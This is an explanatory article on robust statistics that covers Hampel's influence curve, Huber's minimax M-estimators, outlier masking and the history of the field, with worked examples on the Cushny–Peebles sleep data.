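# Hampel's Influence Curve, Gross-Error Sensitivity and Bounded-Influence Estimation

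## Why can one bad observation ruin some estimates and not others?

Robust statistics studies methods whose results stay roughly right when the data depart a little from the methods' assumptions. Often the departure is a few bad values, such as a misread dial or a slipped decimal point. In 1968 Frank Hampel introduced the influence curve, which measures how far an estimate moves when a small fraction of the data sits at a chosen point. The largest absolute value of that curve is the gross-error sensitivity. Bounded-influence estimation seeks estimators that keep this sensitivity finite and lose as little accuracy as possible on good data.

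Ten old measurements are enough to show the problem. Cushny and Peebles published a study in 1905 of what certain drugs did to patients' sleep. The same patients slept under a control condition and under three drug conditions, according to R Documentation's *A data set from Cushny and Peebles (1905)*, a help page for the statistics software R. For each of ten patients, take the extra sleep from one drug minus the extra sleep from another. In hours, the three lowest differences are 0.0, 0.8 and 1.0. Then come 1.2, 1.3 (for two patients), 1.4 and 1.8, and the two highest are 2.4 and 4.6.

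According to R Documentation's *Cushny and Peebles Prolongation of Sleep Data*, Student (the pen name of William Gosset) used these differences in 1908 as the first illustration of the paired t-test, and Fisher cited them in 1925. One patient's difference, 4.6, is far from the other nine. The table gives the average and the median (the middle value, or the midpoint of the two middle values) for all ten patients, for the nine without the 4.6, and for all ten with the 4.6 mistyped as 46.

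| Data | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| Without the 4.6 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 46 in place of 4.6 | 5.72 | 1.30 |

Nine of the ten patients gained 2.4 hours or less, so a mean of 5.72 hours doesn't represent them. If the tenth value is x, the mean is 1.12 + x/10, so each extra hour in that value raises the mean by six minutes, without limit. The median stays between 1.25 and 1.30 hours whatever x is.

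### Estimators and distributions

An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from a sample. A distribution F gives, for every number x, the probability F(x) that an observation is at most x. A sample of n observations has its own distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each observation. In the sleep data, each patient has weight 0.1.

Most of the theory relies on treating an estimator as a function of a distribution, either a sample's own or a theoretical one. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, calls such a function a statistical functional and writes it T. The mean integrates x over the distribution, and the median returns the smallest x at which F(x) reaches one half. (On an even-sized sample this differs slightly from the usual midpoint rule, but for the recorded sleep data both give 1.3.) Applying T to the sample's own distribution gives the estimate, and applying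 it to the distribution that produced the sample gives the quantity that the estimate approaches as the sample grows. This approach ignores the order in which the observations arrived, so it suits independent repeated measurements but not a time series.

The functional T lets us check whether an estimator estimates the right quantity. Suppose a model has a distribution F_θ for each value of an unknown parameter θ. An estimator is Fisher consistent if T(F_θ) = θ for every θ, that is, if it returns the true parameter when the data follow the model exactly. The mean and median are both Fisher consistent for the centre of a normal distribution, because the centre is both its mean and its median. The average absolute deviation from the mean is not Fisher consistent for the standard deviation σ of normal data. It approaches about 0.80σ as the sample grows, so a statistician who wants σ must multiply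 it by about 1.25.

Two Fisher-consistent estimators can still differ in how much they vary from sample to sample. For most estimators, the error shrinks like 1/√n, and in large samples √n times the error is approximately normal with a fixed variance V, called the large-sample variance. An estimator's efficiency is the smallest V that any regular estimator can reach under the model, divided by the estimator's own V.

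On normal data with variance 1, the mean has V = 1, and no estimator does better. The median has V = 1/(4f(θ)²), where f(θ) is the height of the density at the centre. For the normal curve that height is 1/√(2π), so V = π/2 ≈ 1.57 and the efficiency of the median is 2/π ≈ 0.637. The median therefore needs about 157 observations to match the precision of the mean with 100. This large loss of efficiency on normal data is the main reason people don't replace every mean with a median.

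### When a small fraction of the data is bad

Real data are never exactly normal. The standard way to describe a small departure is the contamination model, in which observations come from the mixture

(1 − ε)F + εH.

Here F is the model, H is any other distribution, and ε is the fraction of bad data. Each measurement independently comes from F with probability 1 − ε and from H otherwise.

Nagy works through a mild case. F is the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and H is normal with the same centre and a standard deviation of 3. Nothing here is wildly wrong, and both estimators still aim at zero. The bad values have variance 9, so the large-sample variance of the mean rises to 1 + 8ε. The median depends only on the height of the density at the centre, which falls slightly, by a factor of 1 − 2ε/3. The variance of the mean divided by the variance of the median is then

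2(1 + 8ε)(3 − 2ε)² / (9π).

The ratio is 0.64 at ε = 0, as before, and 0.83 at 5% contamination. At 10% the two estimators are practically level, and at 15% the median is ahead with a ratio of 1.13. The median overtakes the mean at under 3% if H has a standard deviation of 5, and at any ε above zero if H has infinite variance. A plot would give little warning, since the mixed density at 15% looks very much like an ordinary bell curve.

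So far the bad values were symmetric about the right answer. If they all lie on one side, the estimates are biased as well as noisy. The mean moves by ε times the mean of H, which can be any amount. The median moves at most to the point where the standard normal distribution function equals 1/(2(1 − ε)). If 10% of the data are bad, the median shifts by at most 0.14 standard deviations, however far out the bad values are.

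### Why not delete the outliers?

Most people who look at the sleep data want to remove the 4.6 and average the rest. Grubbs' test, a formal test for outliers, also rejects the 4.6. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, in the online handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the test, which divides the largest deviation from the mean by the standard deviation. For the 4.6 this gives 3.02/1.23 = 2.46, which exceeds the critical value of 2.29 for ten observations at the 5% level.

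Now suppose the 2.4 and the 4.6 had both become 46. Two of the ten patients have absurd values, yet the statistic *falls* to 1.90 and the test finds no outlier. Raising both values to a million hours would change nothing, because two equal outliers among ten observations can never push the statistic above 1.90. Each outlier inflates the standard deviation used to judge them both. This is called masking, and NIST explains that it can make a test for a single outlier fail when the data contain two or more. The NIST handbook recommends other tests for people who suspect several outliers, but this helps only those who already suspect them.

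The popular rule of rejecting values more than three standard deviations from the mean does even worse on small samples. With ten observations, no value can be more than 9/√10 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule cannot reject any of them. The lone 46 is 2.84 standard deviations out. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a guide for quality-control engineers, Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) warn that certain popular rules cannot identify gross outliers in some situations.

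Better tests reduce masking, but a more basic problem is that many bad values are not outliers at all. Iglewicz and Hoaglin construct a sample of twenty readings in which a wrong instrument setting has spoiled four. One of the four, 17.64, is obvious, but the other three lie between 7.36 and 7.92, among the good readings. They make the same point with the mixture above. If the bad data have a standard deviation of 5 and the analyst flags everything beyond ±3, only about 55% of the bad values are caught. The same rule can also flag good data, since the largest of 100 normally distributed readings exceeds +3 about one time in eight.

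It is also unclear whether the 4.6 is a mistake. That patient may have responded strongly to the drug, in which case the value is part of what the study was meant to find out. A reviewer of Iglewicz and Hoaglin's draft remarked that outliers are sometimes "gems". NIST advises careful thought before deleting a point unless there is reason to believe it is an error.

Deleting the 4.6 also lowers the standard error of the mean, the usual measure of its uncertainty, from 0.39 to 0.22. Much of that gain in precision comes from having removed the observation that disagreed. The rule "run Grubbs' test, then average the survivors" is itself an estimator, and its result can jump. If the tenth patient's value rises from 2.4, the estimate rises with it, reaching 1.51 when the value is about 3.9. Just past that point the test rejects the value and the estimate drops to 1.24, so a change of a minute or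 two in one patient's sleep can move the estimate by a quarter of an hour.

Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, proposed a better way to think about such rules, as insurance policies instead of significance tests. The premium is the efficiency an estimator loses on clean data, and the cover is the accuracy it keeps on contaminated data. Deletion is then one policy among many, and one can compare it with policies that involve no all-or-nothing decision about any point.

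### How hard each observation pulls

Both the mean and the median belong to a large family that makes the comparison easy. An M-estimator (the M is for "maximum likelihood type") is the value t that solves

ψ(x₁, t) + ψ(x₂, t) + … + ψ(xₙ, t) = 0.

The ψ-function determines how strongly each observation pulls on the estimate, and in which direction. The estimate is the value at which these pulls balance. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter under which the observed data are most probable, is the special case in which ψ is the derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter. For normal data with known variance, that derivative is proportional to x − t, so the estimate is the sample mean.

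For the mean, ψ(x, t) = x − t, so each observation pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance from t. The mean is the value of t at which these pulls sum to zero, which is 1.58 in the sleep data. Three patients lie above 1.58, and their upward pulls total 4.06, of which the 4.6 alone contributes 3.02. The downward pulls of the other seven patients balance that total. If the 4.6 is replaced by 46, its pull at t = 1.58 becomes 44.42, and the mean has to rise to 5.72 before the pulls sum to zero again.

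For the median, ψ(x, t) is +1 if x is above t, −1 if it is below, and 0 if it equals t. At t = 1.3, four patients contribute +1, four contribute −1 and two contribute 0, so the contributions sum to zero. The patient at 4.6 contributes +1, the same as the patient at 1.4, and would still contribute +1 if the value were 46.

One bad observation can ruin the mean because the pull of an observation x on the estimate t is x − t, which grows without limit as x moves away. It barely affects the median, where the pull never exceeds 1 in size. However, the median is inefficient for normal data because it uses only which side of t each observation lies on and discards the distances, which carry information. A ψ-function, which sets the pull of each observation, can follow x − t near the centre and level off further out. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, Huber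 (1992) studied contaminated normal data and found estimators between the mean and the median that are, in a sense the paper makes precise, the most robust possible in large samples.

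## How did a theory of robust estimation begin?

According to Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, the word "robustness" seems to have entered statistics in a 1953 paper by George Box on tests of variances. In 1960 John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton, gave the subject its first striking numerical result, which concerned the spread of the data rather than their centre.

The standard deviation and the mean deviation, the average absolute deviation from the mean, had been competing measures of spread for decades. The astronomer Arthur Eddington preferred the mean deviation in practice. In 1920 Ronald Fisher replied that the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation on strictly normal data, and most statisticians considered the question settled.

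Tukey reopened the question with a quiz about the mixture in Nagy's example, a normal population with a small share of a second one three times as wide. He asked whether the 88% rises, falls or stays the same as that share grows from zero, and told readers to think long and carefully before turning over two pages for the answer. The figure rises, and it passes 100% while the share is still very small.

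The two estimators aim at different numbers, so the fair comparison is between their relative errors, meaning the large-sample variance of each divided by the square of what it estimates. For the standard deviation this is (κ − 1)/4, where κ is the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the squared variance. If a fraction ε of the data is wide, the variance is 1 + 8ε, as before, and the average fourth power is 3(1 + 80ε), because tripling a deviation multiplies its fourth power by 81. The mean deviation involves no power above the second, and its relative error is π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1. Dividing the first relative error by the second gives the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation:

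¼ [3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1] ÷ [π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1].

| Fraction of wide observations | Relative efficiency of the mean deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 0.2% | 1.02 |
| 1% | 1.44 |
| 5% | 2.03 |

The two measures are equally efficient at just below ε = 0.0018, so two wide observations in a thousand are enough to reverse their ranking. (Tukey's paper printed 0.018, which Huber later corrected, as Kafadar notes.) Those two observations would be hard to spot in a plot, since about two thirds of the wide population lies within the narrow population's three-standard-deviation range.

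Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, write that Tukey's result surprised most statisticians at the time. According to Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, Fisher was the only statistician Tukey asked who expected a large effect. Tukey had shown that an error too small to detect can reverse the ranking of two estimators under an exact model, but this left open what to use instead. The mean deviation does not solve the problem, because a single distant value can still shift it by any amount.

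### Huber's game against nature

Peter Huber came to Berkeley in 1961 from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. He had started two statistics courses and finished neither. In *A Conversation with Peter Huber* (Buja and Künsch, 2008), he describes reading Abraham Wald's decision theory, which treats a statistical problem as a game between the statistician and nature, and concluding that a theory of robustness would have to be developed through it. Tukey's 1960 paper also influenced him.

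In the 1964 paper each observation is θ plus an error, and the errors follow the contamination model F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the standard normal distribution. The statistician knows ε and picks a ψ-function. Nature picks H, which has to be symmetric about zero. The statistician then pays the large-sample variance of the resulting M-estimator,

V(ψ, F) = ∫ψ² dF / (∫ψ′ dF)².

The numerator is the average squared pull of an observation, which is the noise. The denominator is the squared average slope of ψ. When the slope is steep, the pulls go out of balance quickly as t moves away from θ, so the data determine t precisely. For the mean, ψ(x) = x and V is the variance of F, which can be infinite. The statistician wants the ψ with the smallest worst-case V.

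It helps to look first at nature's side. If the statistician knew F, maximum likelihood would be the best choice, and its variance would be 1/I(F), where I(F) = ∫(f′/f)² f dx is the Fisher information of the density f. Nature should therefore pick the F with the least Fisher information among those the model allows. Huber found this least favourable distribution. Its density is

(1 − ε)/√(2π) · exp(−x²/2) for |x| ≤ k,
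(1 − ε)/√(2π) · exp(k²/2 − k|x|) for |x| > k.

All the contamination lies beyond ±k, where it replaces the normal tails with heavier exponential ones. The added mass must equal ε, so the cut-off k satisfies 2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε), where φ is the normal density. The cut-off is 1.95 for 1% contamination, 1.40 for 5%, and 1.14 for 10%.

The maximum likelihood ψ for this density is its negative log derivative, which is x in the middle and ±k in the tails:

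ψ(x) = max(−k, min(k, x)).

An M-estimator with this ψ is a Huber estimator. An observation within a distance k of the estimate pulls on it in proportion to that distance, as with the mean, and any observation farther away pulls with a constant strength, as with the median.

To see that this ψ solves the game, suppose the statistician plays it and nature looks for a better reply. A contaminating observation adds at most k² to the average in the numerator, and it can't add less than zero to the slope in the denominator. Nature achieves both extremes by putting every contaminating observation outside ±k. The least favourable distribution does this, so no other H produces a larger variance. (A symmetric pair of spikes at plus and minus a million produces exactly the same variance, which is the sense in which the estimator doesn't care how far out the bad values are.) Now suppose nature plays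 the least favourable distribution and the statistician looks for a better ψ. There isn't one, because this ψ is already maximum likelihood for that distribution. Neither side gains by moving. The variance at this point is

[(1 − ε)·A + εk²] / [(1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1)]²,

where A is the average of ψ² under the normal distribution.

Huber was surprised by the exponential tails and had expected much heavier ones. The tails are probably lighter than he expected because distant contamination is easy to recognize. A maximum likelihood estimator built for very heavy tails would discount the distant values heavily. Bad values a little beyond k are harder to handle, because good values fall there too.

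The formula gives these worst-case variances, which for k = 1 and k = 1.5 agree with the ones in Huber's own table:

| Estimator | Clean data | 1% bad | 5% bad | 10% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (k = 0) | 1.571 | 1.603 | 1.741 | 1.939 |
| k = 1 | 1.107 | 1.140 | 1.284 | 1.495 |
| k = 1.5 | 1.037 | 1.078 | 1.258 | 1.522 |
| k = 2 | 1.010 | 1.065 | 1.307 | 1.665 |
| Mean (k = ∞) | 1.000 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

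In Anscombe's insurance terms, the premium at k = 1.5 is 3.7% extra variance on clean data. The exact choice of k also matters little. At 5% contamination the smallest possible worst-case variance is 1.256, at k = 1.40, and at k = 1.5 it is only 0.002 higher. The mean has a larger variance, 1.40, even under 5% of Tukey's mild contamination, which is not the worst case.

Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's paper the founding paper of the field because it was the first to define mathematically what it means for a model to be *approximately* valid. The 1964 paper also considered another definition, which includes all symmetric distributions whose distribution function stays within ε of the normal one at every point, and solved that version for ε up to about 0.03. *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*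 (1972) extended the solution to larger ε.

### Why the contamination had to be symmetric

The weak point is the assumption that H is symmetric, which keeps the bias at zero. Real mistakes often fall on one side, as a slipped decimal point does, and then the estimate settles on a wrong value. The random error shrinks as the sample grows, but this shift doesn't. If 1% of the data lies far out on the right and k = 1.5, the estimate shifts by about 0.017 standard deviations. With ten observations the standard error is around 0.33, far larger than the shift, but with ten thousand it is about 0.01, which is smaller. In the limit of infinite data only the bias would count, and comparing variances would not help in choosing an estimator.

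If bias is the only criterion, the median is better than the Huber estimator. With 10% of the data bad and all on one side, the median can shift by about 0.14 standard deviations, while the Huber estimator with k = 1.5 can shift by about 0.19. Huber proved that no location estimator of a reasonable kind has a smaller worst bias than the median. Loh (2023), in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, still divides Huber's side of the subject into minimax bias and minimax variance.

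Andreas Buja raised the symmetry criticism with Huber in the 2005 interview that Buja and Künsch published. Huber agreed that the large-sample theory was unsatisfactory, since 1% contamination means something different with ten observations than with a thousand. But he thought that later work, published between 1965 and 1968, had essentially settled the question, and he called that work "the real thing".

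That work started from tests. To decide between two possible centres, −a and +a, a statistician multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations. One wild observation can contribute a ratio large enough to decide the test alone, so Huber put an upper and a lower bound on each ratio. For normal data the logarithm of the ratio is 2ax, and bounding it gives the same ψ as before, a straight line that goes flat at both ends. Confidence limits built from such tests are optimal for a finite sample and for any contamination, symmetric or not.

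This is a strong reply to a slightly different question, about confidence limits of a given length rather than variance. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar took up the original question in its large-sample form in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*. They allowed nonsymmetric contamination, minimised criteria that combine variance with bias, and obtained confidence intervals with the smallest possible worst-case length.

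### The sleep data again

In Huber's game, the good data have a standard deviation of 1. Real data require an estimate of scale, and an outlier inflates the ordinary standard deviation. The usual choice is therefore the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the observations from their own median. For the sleep data, the median is 1.3 hours and the median distance from it is 0.4 hours. Multiplying this distance by 1.483 makes it Fisher consistent for the standard deviation of normal data, and gives 0.593 hours. With k = 1.5, a patient's pull on the estimate stops growing at a distance of 0.89 hours from it.

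Three patients lie further than that from the centre, one below it at 0.0 and two above it at 2.4 and 4.6. The other seven values sum to 8.8. The low patient's pull of −0.89 cancels one of the two high pulls of +0.89, so the balance equation is 8.8 − 7t + 0.89 = 0, which gives t = 1.38.

This number is also the plain average of the data after moving 0.0 up to 0.49 and both 2.4 and 4.6 down to 2.27. This is close to a principle that Tukey learned from Charles Winsor, that the size of a wild observation is untrustworthy but its direction is still informative. The number is also a weighted average in which the patient at 4.6 has weight 0.28, the one at 2.4 has 0.88, the one at 0.0 has 0.64, and the others have 1. Computer programs usually find the estimate as a weighted average, recomputing the weights and the average in turn until both stop changing.

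The estimate stays at 1.38 if the 4.6 becomes 46, and also if both the 2.4 and the 4.6 become 46, the case in which Grubbs' test detected no outlier.

Hampel ran a dozen or so estimators on the same ten numbers. The mean was 1.58 hours, and all the other estimates fell between 1.24 and 1.40. The 95% confidence interval for the mean ran from 0.70 to 2.46. For the 20% trimmed mean, which drops the two lowest and two highest values, the interval ran from 0.87 to 1.79, about half the length. Hampel advised reporting 1.3 and treating the differences among the robust estimators as negligible.

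### Hampel's thesis and the Princeton year

Huber's solution depends on a fixed ε and on a model simple enough that its least favourable distribution can be found. In his 1968 thesis at Berkeley, Frank Hampel instead studied the effect of an infinitely small amount of contamination. He measured it with a derivative, the influence curve, which exists for many estimators and models and doesn't require solving a game. He also treated robustness as continuity, so that a small change in the distribution should cause only a small change in the behaviour of the estimator, and introduced the breakdown point, the fraction of bad data at which an estimator becomes useless. For the centre of normal data, the most efficient estimator with a given bound on its influence curve is again Huber's.

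Hampel then joined Huber in Zurich, partly by accident. The university there wanted to hire the mathematician Volker Strassen, but the post included statistical consulting, which Strassen refused to do. As Huber tells it in Buja and Künsch, Strassen negotiated permission to bring a young person to do it, and that person was Hampel.

In the academic year 1970–71 Huber, Hampel and Peter Bickel were at Princeton for a seminar on robustness with Tukey. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, recalls that most of them would have preferred to work on regression. Just before Christmas David Andrews proposed a joint project on the narrower problem of estimating a single centre, because only a topic they believed they understood could be finished by early June. Andrews, Bickel, Hampel, Huber, W. H. Rogers and Tukey wrote the resulting book, *Robust Estimates of Location*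 (1972).

The group tested 68 estimators in about 40 situations, each a combination of an error distribution and a sample size. Most samples had 20 observations, and the others had 5, 10 or 40. Nearly all the error distributions were produced by dividing a normal variable by an independent positive one. Depending on the divisor, the ratio has a normal distribution, a contaminated normal, a Student's t-distribution or the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. In a separate "one-wild" case, exactly one observation in each sample came from a distribution with ten times the standard deviation of the others.

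The family was chosen for ease of computing as much as for realism. Simulation noise easily exceeded the differences between good estimators, and computer time was scarce. Tukey's remedy, which he called a Monte Carlo swindle, used the divisors, which are known in the simulation but not available to the estimator. Given the divisors, the data are normal with known variances, and the variance of the best weighted average follows from a formula. Only the average squared difference between that weighted average and the estimator under test has to be simulated, and for a good estimator the difference is small.

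Huber estimators, trimmed means and the Hodges–Lehmann estimator (the median of the averages of all pairs of observations) did quite well. All of them treat outliers as if they were closer to the rest of the data. M-estimators whose ψ returns to zero for very distant values, a type Hampel had proposed, did even better when the data contained distant outliers.

One finding, which came from looking through printouts, was that the error of the "shorth" (the mean of the shortest half of the sample) shrank like n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2).

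The original study left out the procedure most people use, which is to reject outliers and average what remains. Bickel, Hampel and Huber tested it in further simulations in 1972. When the gross errors lay far from the rest of the sample, the rejection rules did about as well as the best robust estimators. When the distribution had only somewhat more mass in its flanks than the normal, so that good and bad values overlapped, the rules did considerably worse and differed a great deal from one another. Hampel concluded that a reasonable rejection rule usually isn't very good but can often "at least prevent the worst".

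Hampel wrote that the study had included the mean only marginally, for reference, "to show how bad it is". That verdict partly reflects the study's design. Kafadar notes that the group considered only long-tailed departures from normality, under which the mean is unlikely to do well. The group left out flat, short-tailed errors, for which the mean easily beats the median, and skewed errors.

The participants argued over how long the tails should be. Huber had to persuade Tukey to include the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, because Tukey thought it was too close to the normal. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution was too long-tailed to be of practical interest. The mean is only 50% efficient for this distribution, so how one judges the mean depends heavily on whether one considers the distribution nearly normal or absurd. Huber thought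 the truth lay somewhere in between.

### Are real data that bad?

Robust estimation protects against gross errors, meaning misreadings, copying mistakes, wrong decimal points and measurements of the wrong thing. Hampel collected the available evidence on how often these occur and concluded that data usually contain 5 to 10% wrong values. Paul Olmstead put the share of "wild shots" in engineering data at about 10%. Cuthbert Daniel considered anything from under 1% to 20% usual for industrial data. A spot check of a clinic's medical records found 8 to 12%. Freedman compared different stations' readings of the same seismograms and identified 5% as certain errors and another 2% as suspected ones.

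This is thin evidence for a general rule. One of the figures comes from a remark made at a conference, and people who look for errors tend to work with data that have them. Daniel also knew of a set of about 3,000 values with no errors, though he thought it rather exceptional.

But a Huber estimator can be better than the mean with far less than 10% contamination. Under Tukey's mild contamination, the estimator with k = 1.5 has a lower variance than the mean once about 0.7% of the data is bad. At 5%, its variance is 1.16, compared with 1.40 for the mean. Below 0.7%, its variance is at most 3.7% higher than the mean's.

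The mean can also lose efficiency when the data contain no mistakes. Long series of careful measurements in astronomy and geodesy should be the best examples of the normal law, but they have slightly longer tails than a normal distribution. Harold Jeffreys analysed nine long series and concluded that good observations made under uniform conditions follow t-distributions with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom. For those distributions the mean is 80% to 93% efficient and the standard deviation 40% to 83%, while an analyst who assumes normal errors believes both are 100% efficient.

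The objection is stronger when the large values are correct and the average is what one wants to know. Hampel's example is a distribution of incomes, which has practically no upper limit. An estimator that limits the influence of the richest households would estimate the wrong quantity. His advice was to find a suitable model if possible, to watch the tails with great care, and otherwise to "hope and pray".

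## What does the influence curve measure, and how is it computed?

The influence curve records how fast an estimate moves as the fraction of bad data rises from zero. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats this rate as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, with the estimator viewed as a functional. The rate depends on where the bad data sit, so there is one value for each point x, and together these values form a curve:

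IC(x; T, F) = limit, as t falls to 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t.

Here T is the functional, F is the distribution of the good data, δₓ is the distribution that puts all its probability on the single point x, and t is the fraction of the data placed at x. (Earlier sections used t for the trial value of an M-estimate, which this section calls θ.) The mixture (1 − t)F + tδₓ is the contamination model with every bad value at x. The numerator is the shift in the estimate, and dividing by t turns the shift into a rate. If the influence curve equals 2 at some x, moving 1% of the data to x shifts the estimate by about 0.02. Most later texts call the curve the influence function.

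### Working out the curve

*Estimates Viewed as Functionals*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, computes the influence curve by writing the estimator as a functional, applying it to the mixture, differentiating with respect to t, and setting t = 0.

For the mean, the mixture has average (1 − t)μ + tx, where μ is the mean of F. Subtracting μ leaves t(x − μ), and dividing by t gives

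IC(x) = x − μ.

The ratio is the same for every t, so the limit is trivial. The curve is a straight line with no upper or lower bound.

The median takes more care. Suppose F has median m and a density f that is continuous and positive there, and write m_t for the median of the mixture. Put x above m. As t shrinks, m_t returns to m, because contamination can push the median no further than the point where F equals 1/(2(1 − t)). For small enough t, then, x lies above m_t and the added mass contributes nothing to the probability below m_t:

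(1 − t)F(m_t) = 1/2.

Differentiating both sides gives −F(m_t) + (1 − t)f(m_t)·dm_t/dt = 0. At t = 0 the first term is −1/2, so the derivative is 1/(2f(m)). If x lies below m, the added mass counts on the left, the equation becomes (1 − t)F(m_t) + t = 1/2, and the derivative is −1/(2f(m)). If x equals m, the median doesn't move. Hence

IC(x) = sign(x − m) / (2f(m)),

which is ±1.253 for standard normal data.

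The textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* gives the same derivation for any quantile. If a proportion p of the distribution lies below the quantile and the density there is f, an added observation above the quantile raises it at rate p/f, and one below lowers it at rate (1 − p)/f. For the 90th percentile of normal data, these rates are 5.1 and 0.57. Both are finite, but the upward rate is four times the median's because the density is lower there, so the quantile must move further to pass a given share of the data.

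For a general M-estimator, T(F) is the θ at which the average of ψ(Y, θ) over F is zero. Write E for that average and θ_t for the estimate under the mixture. Then

(1 − t)·Eψ(Y, θ_t) + t·ψ(x, θ_t) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to t gives

−Eψ(Y, θ_t) + (1 − t)·[dEψ(Y, θ)/dθ]·dθ_t/dt + ψ(x, θ_t) + t·dψ(x, θ_t)/dt = 0,

with the bracket evaluated at θ = θ_t. At t = 0 the opening term vanishes because θ₀ solves the original equation, and the closing term vanishes because of its factor t. Solving for dθ_t/dt gives

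IC(x) = ψ(x, θ) / [−dEψ(Y, θ)/dθ].

For a location estimator, ψ depends only on x − θ, and the denominator is Eψ′(Y − θ), the average slope of ψ. The influence curve is therefore ψ divided by a constant. The steeper the average slope, the less θ has to move to make the ψ values sum to zero again after a new observation is added.

The Huber estimator with k = 1.5 has a ψ with slope 1 within 1.5 of the centre and slope 0 beyond. The average slope on normal data is the share of the data in that range, 0.866, so the influence curve levels off at 1.5/0.866 = 1.73. The median's ψ is flat except for a jump, but Eψ = 1 − 2F(θ) still has derivative −2f(m) at the median m, so the formula again gives 1/(2f(m)).

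These heights are accurate only for small contamination. With 1% of the data far out on one side, the curve predicts a shift of 0.017 for the Huber estimator, which matches the true shift. At 10%, it predicts 0.17 for the Huber estimator and 0.125 for the median, but the true shifts are 0.19 and 0.14.

Estimating the scale from the sample adds a term to the influence curve, and the UBC notes include that term in their derivation. It is proportional to the average of u·ψ′(u), where u = (x − m)/s is the signed distance from the centre m in units of the scale s. If F is symmetric and ψ is odd, that average is zero and the curve is s·ψ(u)/Eψ′(u). With skewed data the extra term stays.

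### One more patient

In practice F is unknown and there is only a sample. Tukey's sensitivity curve puts the sample's own distribution in place of F and gives the new point the weight of one extra observation, t = 1/(n + 1):

SC(x) = (n + 1)·[T(x₁, …, xₙ, x) − T(x₁, …, xₙ)].

This example fixes the values for the nine sleep patients other than the one with 4.6, and varies a tenth value. For the nine fixed values, the mean is 1.244 hours, the median is 1.30, and the Huber estimate (k = 1.5, with scale from the median absolute deviation) is 1.257. The table gives each estimate on all ten values, followed by its sensitivity.

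| Tenth value | Mean | SC | Median | SC | Huber | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.12 | −1.24 | 1.25 | −0.50 | 1.15 | −1.11 |
| 1.3 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.25 | −0.07 |
| 2.4 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| 4.6 | 1.58 | 3.36 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| 46 | 5.72 | 44.76 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.38 | 1.27 |

One can also plot the estimate against the tenth value, which gives the same shape as the sensitivity curve, with the vertical axis shifted and compressed tenfold.

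The mean's sensitivity is x − 1.244, which is the influence curve with the sample average in place of μ. The median's is lopsided because two of the nine patients share the value 1.3, so an extra high value leaves the median at 1.3. The Huber curve levels off once the tenth value passes about 2.27. Its height there is the maximum of ψ, 0.89 hours, divided by the average slope of ψ. The average slope is 0.7 because seven of the ten patients lie where the slope is 1, so the height is 0.89/0.7 = 1.27. The rule "run Grubbs' test, then average the survivors" has the same sensitivity as the mean until the tenth value reaches about 3.9, where the sensitivity is 2.7. Beyond that, it drops to zero.

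The jackknife, a general method for finding standard errors, works by removing observations. Taking xᵢ out of a sample of n is the same as adding a *negative* mass t = −1/(n − 1) at xᵢ, as the UBC notes point out. Put that t into the ratio that defines the influence curve, and the result is

rᵢ = (n − 1)·[T(all the data) − T(all the data except xᵢ)].

The quantity rᵢ estimates the influence of the i-th observation. The jackknife standard error is the square root of Σrᵢ² / (n(n − 1)). For the mean, rᵢ is xᵢ minus the average, so the patient at 4.6 hours has an rᵢ of 3.02, and the formula gives the usual standard error of 0.39 hours.

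The method fails for the median of the sleep data. Whichever patient is left out, the median of the other nine is 1.3, so all ten influences and the standard error are zero. The tie at 1.3 makes this an extreme case, but the problem is general. In any sample of even size, the median's rᵢ depend only on the gap between the two middle observations, and n times that gap keeps fluctuating no matter how large the sample gets.

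### Von Mises's expansion

A derivative is useful because it supplies a straight-line approximation. Von Mises (1947), in *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Differentiable Statistical Functions*, developed such approximations for statistical functionals two decades before Hampel's thesis. Write Fₙ for the sample's own distribution. Since Fₙ is the average of the point masses at the observations, a linear approximation to T turns into an average over the observations:

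T(Fₙ) = T(F) + [IC(x₁) + … + IC(xₙ)]/n + remainder.

The estimate equals its target plus the average influence of the observations plus a remainder. The influence curve averages to zero over F, because contaminating F with more of F changes nothing. By the central limit theorem, the middle term is then approximately normal and shrinks like 1/√n. If the remainder shrinks faster than that, the large-sample variance of the estimator is the average squared influence,

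V = E[IC(X)²].

For the mean the remainder is zero. For the variance functional, which returns σ², the same routine gives the influence curve (x − μ)² − σ². The sample variance (with divisor n) equals the average of the (xᵢ − μ)² minus (x̄ − μ)², where x̄ is the sample mean, so the remainder is exactly −(x̄ − μ)², which shrinks like 1/n. The curve is negative near the centre, where an extra observation lowers the variance, and grows with the square of the distance further out. Its average square involves fourth powers of the deviations, which is why fourth powers appear in Tukey's comparison of the standard deviation and the mean deviation.

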